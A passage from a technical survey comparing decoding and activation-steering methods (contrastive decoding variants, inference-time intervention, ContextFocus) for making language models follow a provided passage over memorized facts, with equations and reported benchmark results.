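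COIECD, by Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, keeps $\alpha$ fixed and applies the contrast only to some tokens. It starts from an observation about generated text: the entropy of a model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are, usually stays within a narrow band. A token whose surprise departs too far from that band may signal a conflict. Writing $g(y)$ for the logarithm of CAD's ratio, the score of a token is

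$$s(y) = \begin{cases} \log p(y \mid x) + \alpha\, g(y) & \text{inside the band} \\ \log p(y \mid c, x) + \alpha\, g(y) & \text{outside the band} \end{cases}$$

At the usual $\alpha = 1$, the first line reduces to the ordinary prediction with the passage, and the second line is CAD.

To define the band, Yuan and colleagues take each token's surprise with the passage, $I(y) = -\log p(y \mid c,x)$, subtract the entropy $H$ of the prediction without it, and apply a softmax:

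$$p_\delta(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[I(y) - H\big]$$

A token is inside the band if $p_\delta(y)$ lies between $\frac{1}{\lambda}\min p_\delta$ and $\lambda \max p_\delta$, with $\lambda = 0.25$. If only one token falls below the lower limit, the limit drops to zero.

But $H$ is the same number for every token, so the softmax cancels it, and $p_\delta(y)$ is proportional to $1/p(y \mid c,x)$. The band therefore doesn't depend on the prediction without the passage. For likely tokens, if at least two have more than a quarter of the top token's probability, COIECD applies CAD to those tokens. Otherwise, it leaves the top token unchanged. The upper limit only affects the least likely tokens in the vocabulary. The rule as published thus detects uncertainty between candidates, whether or not memory is the cause. In the example above, 0.20 is more than a quarter of 0.70, so COIECD applies the contrast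 and picks the wrong answer.

In the original experiments, COIECD improved on both greedy decoding and CAD for unaltered Natural Questions. FLAN-T5-3B scored 46.0% with greedy decoding, 38.9% with CAD and 48.8% with COIECD, and LLaMA2-13B went from 46.5% to 47.4%. Later results were mixed. Wang and colleagues found almost no effect on NQ-Swap (50.8%, against 51.6% with greedy decoding), whereas in *Accept or Repair* COIECD performed almost identically to CAD, with the same gains and losses. The settings may explain part of this difference, since Wang and colleagues used the original values and *Accept or Repair* chose them on separate data. A smaller $\lambda$ applies the contrast to more tokens and brings the method closer to CAD.

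Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, also take confidence into account. Their method combines the two predictions as $p(y \mid c,x)^{\lambda_t}\, p(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda_t}$, with a weight $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1 that it recomputes at every token (it has nothing to do with COIECD's $\lambda$). With the published settings, their equations simplify to

$$\lambda_t = \sigma\big(5 \log m_t - D_t - \Delta H_t\big)$$

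Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $m_t$ is the gap between the two most likely tokens when the passage is included. $D_t$ is the Rényi divergence of order ½, another measure of distance between the predictions, and $\Delta H_t$ is how much the passage reduces entropy.

Khandelwal and colleagues write that more conflict should push $\lambda_t$ toward 1, but in this formula a larger $D_t$ lowers $\lambda_t$. A weight between 0 and 1 also can't put the passage's answer first when the memorized answer ranks first in both predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the reported results. On NQ-Swap, Llama-3-70B improved from 55.7% to 88.3%, compared with 81.3% for CAD, and it also improved on all five other question sets. Jiang and colleagues list the method with a total weight of $\lambda_t + 1$ on the passage's prediction, which would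 make it extrapolate as CAD does, so the software may differ from the printed equation. The released code also keeps the model from ending its answer within the first five tokens, which matters for short answers. When Tao and Agrawal removed this restriction, accuracy on their distractor passages rose from 17.6% to 64.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

No-Worse CAD, Tao and Agrawal's own method, mostly avoids contrast. At each token it compares the divergence $D$ between the predictions with a threshold, and does the same with each prediction's margin, the gap between its two most likely tokens. It then chooses which logits $z$ to use:

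$$z = \begin{cases} z_{\text{without}} & \text{if } D \le 0.3 \text{ and the margin without the passage is at least } 0.30 \\ z_{\text{with}} & \text{otherwise, if the margin with the passage is at least } 0.05 \\ z_{\text{contrast}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the first condition holds at every step, greedy decoding is guaranteed to produce the same answer that the model would have given without the passage. But the divergence can be small either because the passage agrees with the model's own answer or because it contradicts that answer and moves the prediction too little. CAD was designed for the second case. In the Argentina example, the divergence is small and the model is confident without the document, so No-Worse CAD ignores the document and outputs "Two".

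| Method | Agreeing passage | Argentina document |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | right | "Two" (outdated) |
| CAD, $\alpha = 1$ | wrong | "Three" |
| AdaCAD | right | "Three" |
| COIECD | wrong | "Three" |
| CoCoA | right | "Two" |
| No-Worse CAD | right | "Two" |

CoCoA gives these answers under either reading of its formula. When two candidates are nearly tied given the passage, $m_t$ is small and $\lambda_t$ falls almost to zero.

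Tao and Agrawal's threshold sweep shows the same trade-off on real questions. When they used only the first condition and raised the divergence threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 94.4% on questions the model had right without a distractor passage, but fell from 83.3% to 45.5% on questions where it needed the passage.

No-Worse CAD improves almost all exact-match scores. Llama-3.1-8B went from 35.2% with ordinary decoding to 48.6% on unaltered Natural Questions, and from 50.6% to 54.6% on NQ-Swap. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, the score on the unaltered questions rose only from 79.2% to 79.8%, so most of the exact-match gain there came from the form of the answers. On NQ-Swap the judged score still rose from 62.2% to 67.0%, though in *Accept or Repair*, Lee and colleagues measured a gain of just 0.3 points on counterfactual passages. The design would suggest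 a small effect, since the method uses the contrast for only 1 to 2% of tokens and otherwise copies one of two ordinary predictions.

The most discouraging evidence on varying the strength comes from Jiang and colleagues, who retested most of these methods in June 2026 on four models without instruction training. CAD, COIECD and CoCoA all averaged below greedy decoding on every model, CoCoA by 5 to 24 points. AdaCAD came closest to matching greedy decoding, scoring 0.1 points above it on Llama-2-13B and 2.0 to 3.5 below it on the others. Differences in test setup probably explain much of the conflict with the CoCoA paper. Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding scores 85.7% on TriviaQA in one study and 54.4% in the other, so the prompts, the questions or the scoring must differ.

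Jiang and colleagues also tried fixed strengths below zero, which blend the two predictions. On passages that agreed with its memory, Llama-3-8B scored 65% with greedy decoding, 21% with CAD at $\alpha = 1$, and 82% at $\alpha = -0.25$, where memory gets a quarter of the weight. For that model, the best results on these passages came from adding some of the memory's prediction, whereas CAD subtracts it.

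### Changing the comparison prompt

All the methods so far compare the full prompt with the question alone. Removing the passage also requires changing the instruction, because "Answer the question using the passage" makes no sense without a passage. CAD's contrast therefore mixes the effect of the passage with the effect of telling the model to use it.

Two methods from 2024 each isolate one of these effects. Random-passage contrastive decoding, by Zhao and colleagues, replaces the passage with one from another question, so the comparison prompt keeps its usual form but contains no relevant evidence. Instructive Decoding, by Kim and colleagues, contrasts the prompt with an altered instruction. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the comparison prompt keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it and answer from its own knowledge. A name that merely occurs in the passage,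 such as "Zooey Rice", then appears in both prompts, so it should gain less from the contrast.

Lee and colleagues combine the two in factorized contrastive decoding, published in November 2026. Let $\ell(y)$ be a token's log-probability under the full prompt, $\ell_D(y)$ its log-probability with the opposite directive, and $\ell_E(y)$ with another question's passage as evidence. The method scores each token as

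$$s(y) = \ell(y) + \gamma_D\big(\ell(y) - \ell_D(y)\big) + \gamma_E\big(\ell(y) - \ell_E(y)\big)$$

and uses $\gamma_D = 1.0$ and $\gamma_E = 0.5$ for all models and passage tests. With $\gamma_E = 0$ the formula is Instructive Decoding, and with $\gamma_D = 0$ it is random-passage decoding.

The reason for separate strengths is a measurement on 200 questions, each with its original and its swapped passage. Lee and colleagues let six models answer from the full prompt, then checked how much less likely the same answers became when they replaced either the passage or the directive. Replacing the passage lowered the log-probability by a median of 22 times as much as replacing the directive. The directive mattered most in conflicts. Its median effect fell by 59%, from 0.37 with swapped passages to 0.15 with original ones (in natural-log units), while the passage's effect fell by only 31%. Strengthening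 the directive contrast should therefore do less damage on passages that agree with the model.

The experiments used Qwen3 models of four sizes, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The table gives the average change from ordinary sampling, in points. *Accept or Repair* uses the same baseline runs and supplies the figures for COIECD and No-Worse CAD. The last column gives the number of tokens the model processes relative to ordinary sampling.

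| Method | Comparison prompt | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | question alone | +7.8 | −2.1 | 1.2× |
| COIECD | question alone | +7.7 | −1.9 | 1.2× |
| AdaCAD | question alone | +3.2 | +0.1 | 1.2× |
| No-Worse CAD | question alone | +0.3 | +0.1 | 1.2× |
| Random passage | another passage | +5.8 | −0.3 | 2.0× |
| Instructive Decoding | opposite directive | +5.8 | 0.0 | 2.0× |
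| Factorized | both, separately | +7.2 | +0.8 | 3.1× |

On ordinary passages, CAD gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that sampling had answered correctly, compared with 3.7% for the factorized method. When Lee and colleagues doubled every strength, CAD's loss on ordinary passages grew to 7.7 points, while the factorized method lost only 1.2. On ConFiQA, which they had not used to choose the strengths, the factorized method gained 7.1 points, compared with 6.3 for Instructive Decoding and 3.5 for CAD.

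The 0.8-point gain on ordinary passages comes from Mistral-7B, which gained 7 points. The other five models lost about 0.4 points on average, compared with about 2.6 under CAD. Mistral tends to answer in full sentences, and every contrastive method shortens its answers, which raises a word-overlap score even if the content stays the same. Shorter answers don't explain the whole result, because the factorized method also had the best overall average under exact match and with Mistral left out.

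Lee and colleagues also tested whether reduced randomness alone could explain the improvement, a control the early summarization tests lacked. Reducing randomness by lowering the sampling temperature, without any contrast, raised the overall average by only 0.2 points, compared with 4.0 for the factorized method. The comparison prompts matter more than the separate strengths, since using a single shared strength lowered the average by only 0.4 points.

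The factorized method takes three times the computation, but it has the better weighted average as long as counterfactual passages make up no more than 82% of the total. In most applications they are probably far rarer than that. CAD takes less computation, and it also gains slightly more when nearly all the passages contradict the model.

The choice of comparison prompt also matters when the context is an instruction. On MemoTrap, using a comparison prompt without the instruction, as CAD does, raised accuracy by 3.1 points, while using one that kept the instruction but asked for a different final word raised it by 6.0 points.

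### Checking the answer before contrasting

CAD mostly harms answers that the passage already supports, so another option is to keep those answers unchanged. Accept-or-Repair, which Lee and colleagues propose in the paper of that name, first samples an answer with ordinary decoding and searches for it in the passage. If the answer appears there, the method returns it. Otherwise it tries CAD and then Instructive Decoding, and returns the first new answer that appears in the passage. It also samples an answer without the passage, and rejects any repair that repeats this answer when the passage better supports a different one.

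This method gained 12.5 points on counterfactual passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones, more than any method in the table, while processing 1.7 times as many tokens as sampling. The improvement on ordinary passages comes from the check. When CAD was the only repair, the check turned CAD's loss of 2.1 points into a gain of 1.3. Much of the counterfactual gain comes from FaithEval's multiple-choice questions, where the method can block the letter of the memorized option. On NQ-Swap it scored 65.2, about the same as the factorized method's 64.9.

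These tests are unusually well suited to a text search. NQ-Swap replaces every mention of the original answer, so a memorized answer usually fails the check. But real documents often mention the outdated fact next to the new one. An article about Twitter's sale might well name Jack Dorsey as a former chief executive, and Accept-or-Repair would then keep "Jack Dorsey" as a supported answer.

### Boosting passage tokens directly

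Some methods drop the comparison prompt and raise the probability of words from the passage. In *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) borrowed this idea from watermarking, which hides a detectable pattern in generated text by slightly favoring certain tokens. The simplest version adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every token in the passage. A second version sets the constant according to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the passage, which takes one extra run of the model at the start. A third gives larger boosts to tokens that receive more attention from the model or are closer in meaning to the rest of the passage.

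The method works better for summaries than for conflicts. On XSum, the second version raised Llama-3-8B's factKB score to 66.9, compared with 45.8 for CAD. On NQ-Swap, Llama-2-13B scored only 26.0% accuracy with the simplest version and 11.1% with the third, compared with 44.9% for CAD and 74.2% for AdaCAD. This is probably because the boost also applies to the passage's common words, which encourages copying. Copying helps a summary stay consistent with its article but does little to select the right name. However, some of the comparisons look unreliable, since COIECD scored 1.5% in the same NQ-Swap test.

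Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, try to find the relevant tokens first. They looked at questions that models answered incorrectly despite having a passage with the answer. The correct first token ranked second to fourth in 43% of these cases and within the top ten in 66%, which supports CAD's premise that the passage often has an effect but too small a one. They then trained a simple classifier on just 100 examples to recognize, from the model's attention, which passage tokens it is using. At each step the method computes

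$$P' = P + \alpha\, H_{\text{norm}}(P)\, U$$

where $P$ is the ordinary prediction, $H_{\text{norm}}$ its entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $U$ a distribution over the passage tokens in use, restricted to the ten most likely next tokens. Because the method adds probability instead of dividing by it, a rare token can't win through an extreme ratio. The entropy factor protects confident correct answers, but it protects confident memorized ones too. Compared with greedy decoding, exact match improved by 17.67% on models without instruction training and by 2.25% on instruction-tuned ones.

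## Inference-time intervention: shifting attention heads along a learned direction

Inference-time intervention (ITI) adds fixed vectors to the outputs of some attention heads. This changes the model's computation, whereas contrastive decoding adjusts the predictions after the model has computed them. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues used ITI to make LLaMA models more truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, LLaMA-7B answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, but with ITI it answered that the pieces will break.

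The idea behind ITI is that a model's activations may contain the right answer even when the model writes a wrong one. Li and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Simple classifiers trained on LLaMA-7B's activations distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model wrote true answers. This comparison favors the classifiers, since guessing is right about half the time, but the best one reached 83.3%, well above chance.

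### The algorithm

1. Collect question–answer pairs labeled true or false. Each TruthfulQA question comes with several true and several false reference answers, which gives 5,918 pairs.
2. Run the model on each pair and record the output of every attention head at the last token. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head outputs 128 numbers.
3. For each head, train a linear probe on four fifths of the pairs. The probe predicts the label from the head's output $a$ as $\mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot a)$, where $w$ is a list of 128 weights.
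4. Test the probes on the remaining fifth and keep the $K$ heads whose probes are most accurate.
5. For each of these heads, choose a direction $\theta$ of length 1 that points from false toward true.
6. Measure $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along $\theta$.
7. While the model writes its answer, add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the head's output at every token.

The strength $\alpha$ therefore counts standard deviations. Li and colleagues chose $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$ after trying a range of values on a tenth of the questions. A shift of 15 standard deviations is large, but it affects fewer than 5% of the heads, and only one direction out of 128 in each. Even moving the chosen heads by 20 standard deviations in a random direction barely changed LLaMA-7B's answers.

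Step 4 matters because many heads appear unrelated to truth when tested with a linear probe. Shifting all 1,024 heads worked less well than shifting the selected ones, even with each approach at its best strength. Shifting individual numbers selected from any head, instead of whole heads, made more answers true (55.3% against 45.1%) but fewer informative (about 71% against 94%). It also raised the model's average loss on web pages, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 2.16 to 4.01, whereas shifting whole heads raised it to 2.41.

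### One constant vector per layer

A head's output has only 128 numbers, so the layer multiplies it by a matrix $Q_h$ to get a vector of the same length as the residual stream (4,096 numbers in LLaMA-7B). ITI adds its shift just before this multiplication. With $a_h$ for the output of head $h$, the residual stream after the attention heads of one layer is

$$x_M = x + \sum_h Q_h\big(a_h + \alpha\sigma_h\theta_h\big) = x + \sum_h Q_h a_h + b, \qquad b = \alpha\sum_h \sigma_h\, Q_h\theta_h$$

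with $\theta_h = 0$ for the heads that ITI leaves alone. Multiplying by a matrix distributes over addition, so the shifts separate from the rest of the sum. What remains, $b$, contains nothing that depends on the prompt or on the current token. However many heads ITI shifts in a layer, the effect is to add the same 4,096 numbers to the stream every time.

A constant added to a layer's output is called a bias, and many networks already have one at this point. Anyone with access to the weights can compute $b$ once, store it as the bias and run the model as usual. Li and colleagues published a version of LLaMA-2-7B with the vectors stored this way. A stored bias acts on every token the model processes, including those in the prompt, so it matches step 7 exactly only if the program also shifts the prompt tokens. Even without a stored bias, ITI needs at most about 130,000 additions per token,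 while the model itself performs billions of multiplications. CAD, by comparison, has to run the whole model a second time for each new token.

### Probe direction and mean shift

Step 5 does not specify how to choose $\theta$. One candidate is the probe direction, the weight vector $w$ scaled to length 1. The other is the mean shift, the vector from the average output for false answers to the average output for true ones. Both point from false toward true, but they can differ a great deal when features are correlated.

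Suppose a head's output has only two features. The average for true answers differs from the average for false answers by $\delta = (1, 0)$, so only the first feature has anything to do with truth. Within each class, both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The mean shift is then simply $(1, 0)$. For data like these, the best linear probe has weights

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

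where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances and covariances. This direction is about 42 degrees away from the mean shift.

The probe uses the second feature to cancel noise. A high value on the first feature may mean that the answer is true, or just that both features happen to be high. Subtracting most of the second feature removes the variation they share, which makes true and false answers easier to tell apart.

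| | Mean shift | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| Unit vector $\theta$ | (1, 0) | (0.74, −0.67) |
| Accuracy as a classifier | 69% | 87% |
| Spread $\sigma$ within a class | 1 | 0.32 |
| Shift $\sigma\theta$ at $\alpha = 1$ | (1, 0) | (0.24, −0.22) |

The probe direction is much better for detecting truth but worse for changing it. Noise cancels along this direction, so the spread is small and the same $\alpha$ moves the activations only about a third as far. (Measured over both classes together, the spreads are 1.12 and 0.49, a slightly less extreme ratio.) The first feature, which is related to truth, moves only a quarter as far. The shift also lowers the second feature, which is unrelated to truth, and so pushes the head toward combinations of values it rarely produces.

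Li and colleagues compared the directions on LLaMA-7B, tuning the strength separately for each. The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by refusing to answer. The last column shows how much the shift changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

| Direction | Best $\alpha$ | True and informative | True | Change on web text (KL) |
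|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 0.06 |
| Probe direction | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 0.06 |
| Mean shift | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

Contrast-consistent search is a method that finds a direction from pairs of opposite answers without using the labels.

The mean shift gained almost three times as much as the probe direction. It also changed the predictions on web text more than four times as much, so part of its advantage may come from taking a larger step. But step length can't be the whole explanation, because the search could have used a larger $\alpha$ for the probe direction but selected a smaller one. It is also unclear how much these scores vary between runs, because the paper lists a standard deviation of 0.0495 for the mean shift under a heading in percent. If that number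 is a fraction, the standard deviation is about 5 points, which is not small compared with the gap of 7.5 points.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give stronger evidence that the direction itself matters. They computed directions from simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then used them to change how LLaMA-2 judged statements about the meanings of Spanish words. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. For the 13B model, the mean-difference direction had an effect of 0.77 and the probe direction 0.13, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

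Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would give the same score on that vector's own probe as the average true statement. In the two-feature example, this rule gives the probe vector a length of 0.74 instead of 0.32. The gap they found is therefore harder to attribute to step length. However, it nearly disappeared in the 70B model, where the effects were 0.58 and 0.55. In the opposite test, making true statements seem false, the probe direction did slightly better (0.99 against 0.89).

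Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI proved a theorem that helps explain these results. Suppose the model computes truth from its activations $x$ with an unknown linear formula $\beta \cdot x + c$. If the formula predicts the labels at least a little better than a constant guess would, then $\beta \cdot \delta$ must be positive, so adding the mean difference $\delta$ always raises the formula's output. For any other direction, there is some $\beta$ that meets the same condition but for which the shift lowers the output.

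The two-feature example shows how this can happen. If the model used $\beta = (1, 1.5)$, its reading would match the labels about 58% of the time. One step along the mean shift would raise the reading by 1, while one step along the probe direction would lower it by 0.26. Shifting along the probe direction would therefore make the model treat answers as less true, even though the probe is the better classifier. The theorem assumes that the model uses a linear formula, and it guarantees only the sign of the change, not its size or the shift's other effects.

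### The results of 2023

The largest reported gains from ITI were on instruction-tuned models. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, improved from 32.5% to 65.1% on the true-and-informative score, and Vicuna, a similar model, improved from 51.5% to 74.0%. Li and colleagues computed the directions on one half of TruthfulQA and tested them on the other half, so the test questions were new but similar to those used to compute the directions.

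With only 5% of the questions used to find the directions, LLaMA-7B with ITI reached 43.5%. Fine-tuning on the same data gave 36.1%, while putting example questions and answers in the prompt gave 49.5%. Adding ITI to that prompt raised the score only to 51.4%. Even in the original experiments, a good prompt helped more than ITI, and most of ITI's gain disappeared when the prompt was already good.

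The score rises and then falls as the shift gets stronger. A weak shift changes little, while a strong one makes the answers less informative, with the model more often saying "I have no comment", which counts as true. With the intervention, Vicuna's share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

These refusals come partly from the test. The standard TruthfulQA prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, and demonstrates this with a question about the square root of a banana. That reply is also the reference answer to some questions, so a direction computed from such answers may represent a tendency to decline as well as to tell the truth.

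ITI also corrected some individual answers and spoiled others. Of 22 questions about superstitions, it corrected 8 and spoiled none. Of 17 about the weather, it corrected 5 and spoiled 1, while 10 stayed wrong. When asked where it never stops raining, LLaMA-7B answered the rain forest without ITI and the desert with it. When asked whether there is a country where everyone loves anime, it correctly said no without ITI but said Japan with it. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) attributes such errors to applying the same strength to every answer, whether or not it needs correcting.

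Li and colleagues also tested the TruthfulQA directions, unadjusted, on other question sets. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. In the first two tests, the model only had to give the true answer a higher probability than one false answer written by GPT-4. Guessing would score 50%, so on Natural Questions the model went from just below chance to just above it. The model also saw no documents, so this result doesn't show how ITI affects a model that has a passage to read.

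### What later variants found about ITI

Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, changed two steps of ITI. To select heads, they replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which can detect patterns that no straight boundary separates. They also averaged activations over the last few tokens of each answer instead of using only the last one. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, LLaMA-2-7B scored 33.5% without intervention, 36.4% with the original ITI and 50.2% with both changes. Either change alone gave 41 to 43%. The last token may be an arbitrary word, so it isn't surprising that the tokens before it also carry information about whether the answer is true.

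The original method did less well in their transfer tests. On ARC, a set of school science questions, ITI lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 40.3%, and on MMLU it made almost no difference (38.5% and 38.6%). It gained 3 points on OpenBookQA, another science set. The improved version gained on all three, but by 7 points at most.

*REAL* (2025) also keeps ITI's shift but selects the heads differently. With the original selection, GPT-5-mini judged Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers true 54.6% of the time but informative only 6.2%. With the new selection, these figures rose to 77.6% and 27.6%. Qwen2.5-7B also improved, from 57.5% to 80.6% true and from 25.8% to 39.8% informative. Either ITI made these models evasive or the newer judge is far stricter than the fine-tuned GPT-3 judges used in 2023. Either way, scores from different papers are not comparable.

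Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that ITI working best on certain heads does not prove that the model stores truth in them. They repeated ITI on Alpaca with 16 heads and confirmed that heads chosen by probes work far better than random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. Then they replaced ITI's vectors with vectors trained directly to make the model prefer true answers. With these, random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the results of fine-tuning the model without restricting the change to particular heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked equally well on their own, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

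ITI's vectors are therefore far from the best that a shift of this kind can achieve. The advantage of the selected heads may arise because the same activations serve both to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. Where a probe finds nothing, the difference between the means is mostly noise, so adding it does nothing useful. (Their trained edits also adjust the strength to each activation, which ITI does not do.)

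Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, move away from shifting activations altogether. CORAL trains a neural network on the residual stream to predict how far the probability of each multiple-choice option is from the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. It then adds the predicted error $\hat r_j$, after subtracting the average over all options, to the option's probability:

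$$p'_j \propto \max\big(p_j + \gamma(\hat r_j - \bar r),\, 0\big)$$

CORAL uses the activations only as evidence and leaves the model's computation unchanged, although the paper calls this steering. It therefore avoids the conflict between reading activations and changing them, so an accurate classifier is what it needs. On RACE, a reading test where each question comes with a passage, CORAL raised Mistral-7B's score from 61.4% with ordinary few-shot prompting to 74.9%. However, CORAL had trained on RACE questions, and it works only when there is a list of options to choose from.

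In the same comparison, ITI had no effect on RACE for any of the three models tested (61.5% for Mistral) and scored below few-shot prompting on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and a set of mathematics questions. These ITI figures may be unreliable, because separate measurements on different models would hardly ever agree as closely as some of them do. For all three models, ITI's accuracy is 96.2% of the few-shot accuracy on MMLU and 61.4% of the few-shot accuracy on the mathematics questions.

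### Truth labels and provided context

Using ITI to make a model follow its context requires the further assumption that a direction learned from true and false answers also points toward answers that a passage supports. The training data give no reason to expect this, because each label records whether an answer is true in the real world, and the model reads the question and answer without any passage.

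The direction might help the model follow an ordinary passage, but if it worked as intended, it would make the model less faithful to a counterfactual one. In the Kyle Korver example, it would favor "shooting guard" over the passage's "center". Consistent with this reasoning, Bi, Liu and colleagues found that methods for improving factuality lower accuracy on counterfactual statements.

Even a true, up-to-date passage can cause the same conflict. Apart from the passage, the model can judge truth only by what it learned in training. If the direction represents agreement with the training texts, it favors the outdated "Two" in the Argentina example over "Three", which is both true and faithful to the passage.

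ITI does not always favor the memorized answer. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B's answers are false about two thirds of the time, so the direction often pushes against the model's default answer. The effect on other questions depends on what the true answers in the training data had in common besides being true, and what the false ones had in common besides being false.

Belrose's theorem guarantees that the mean shift raises any linear feature that predicts the labels better than chance, so it raises unwanted features along with truth, possibly including caution, plausibility and agreement with memorized facts. Marks and Tegmark computed a mean difference from passages unrelated to facts, half ending in a likely word and half in an unlikely one. On LLaMA-2-13B, this direction made false statements seem true with an effect of 0.70, close to the 0.77 of the direction from true and false statements.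 On the Spanish test, true statements also tend to be likely, so the result doesn't show that the two directions are the same. But a direction that favors likely text would work poorly for following a counterfactual passage, because the model usually assigns a low probability to the passage's answer.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested different truth directions by steering a model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Most directions specific to one kind of truth improved the model's answers, while a general one made them worse. The effect was larger when the model was confident, which suggests that steering strengthens correct knowledge rather than correcting wrong answers. Such steering would be unsuited to knowledge conflicts, where the model has to follow the context over a memorized answer it is confident in.

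The direction also changes when the prompt contains a text. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters write responses that supported or rejected a statement, with and without a relevant text in the prompt. For each statement, they computed the difference between the activations for the true and the false response, then measured the angle between the differences obtained with and without the text. The angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and smallest in the middle layers, but never zero. It was larger for texts that contradicted the model's knowledge than for texts that agreed with it. ITI averages over thousands of pairs, which may cancel some of this variation. Still, a direction computed without a text is only roughly right for prompts that contain one, and it is least accurate when the text contradicts the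 model's knowledge.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how truth probes respond to context by giving Llama-2-7B science statements, either alone or after supporting premises. A mean-difference probe trained without premises put the probability that a statement was true at 0.49 when the statement stood alone and 0.71 when it followed supporting premises. But the probe was not very selective. Unrelated premises moved it about 80% as far as supporting ones, and strings of random characters about 70% as far. When they trained the probe on examples with premises, the probability for supported statements rose to 0.86, and irrelevant text had 50 to 60% of the effect of supporting premises.

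Some evidence favors the assumption. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on short factual statements without context. On Llama-3.1-8B, these probes could also distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the question came with a passage, and accurate summaries of news articles from inaccurate ones. The model can't have memorized every detail in those articles, so the summary result suggests that its representation of truth depends partly on the text in its context. But the test contained no counterfactual passages, so a probe that reflected only the model's memorized knowledge could have done well on the questions.

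Model quality may matter too. In the same study, probes trained on positive statements failed on negated ones for all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. The original ITI experiments used models like Llama-2-7B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) still found that the direction varies with the layer and the type of task, and that merely instructing the model to judge correctness changes it significantly. A prompt that tells the model to rely on a document could plausibly change it too.

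Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of the premises in Llama-2-13B, instead of those of the conclusion. Making a premise look less true lowered the probability of the statement it supported by up to about 10 percentage points. This suggests that shifting a passage toward "true" might make a model rely on it more. ITI can't do this selectively, because it adds the same vector to passage tokens and answer tokens.

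Replacing the labels is a more direct solution. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) computes its vector from prompts in which the passage contradicts the model's memory. Adding the vector moves answers toward memory, and subtracting it moves them toward the passage.

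## Activation directions derived from context use

A steering vector for following context needs different training examples from the true and false answers used in ITI. ContextFocus (Anand et al., January 2026) compares a question accompanied by a passage with the same question alone. This requires no labeled answers, and the passage doesn't have to be true.

### How ContextFocus builds its vector

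One pair of prompts asks who played Mike Stivic in the sitcom *All in the Family*. The first prompt tells the model to answer from the provided context and includes a passage that gives the role to Mirai Nagasu, a figure skater. (The actor was Rob Reiner.) The second prompt contains only the question. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts for each of 1,501 NQ-Swap questions and record the residual stream at the last token, in every layer.
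2. For each layer, subtract the activations for the question alone from those for the full prompt, and average the differences.
3. On 200 other questions, add twice the resulting vector at one layer at a time, and keep the layer where the model gives the passage's answer most often.
4. While the model writes an answer, add the vector, multiplied by a strength $m$, to the residual stream at that layer.

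The instruction's wording varies at random among 20 versions so that the vector doesn't depend on one phrasing. The best layer was 13 in Llama-3.1-8B, 11 in Mistral-7B and 32 in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B.

The result is a constant vector, like ITI's mean shift, but ContextFocus adds it to the whole residual stream of one layer instead of to selected heads. ITI's strength is measured in standard deviations, whereas in ContextFocus $m = 1$ moves the activations as far as the passage and the instruction moved them on average. The main experiments all use $m = 2$. Since the test prompts already contain a passage and an instruction, the vector strengthens their existing effect.

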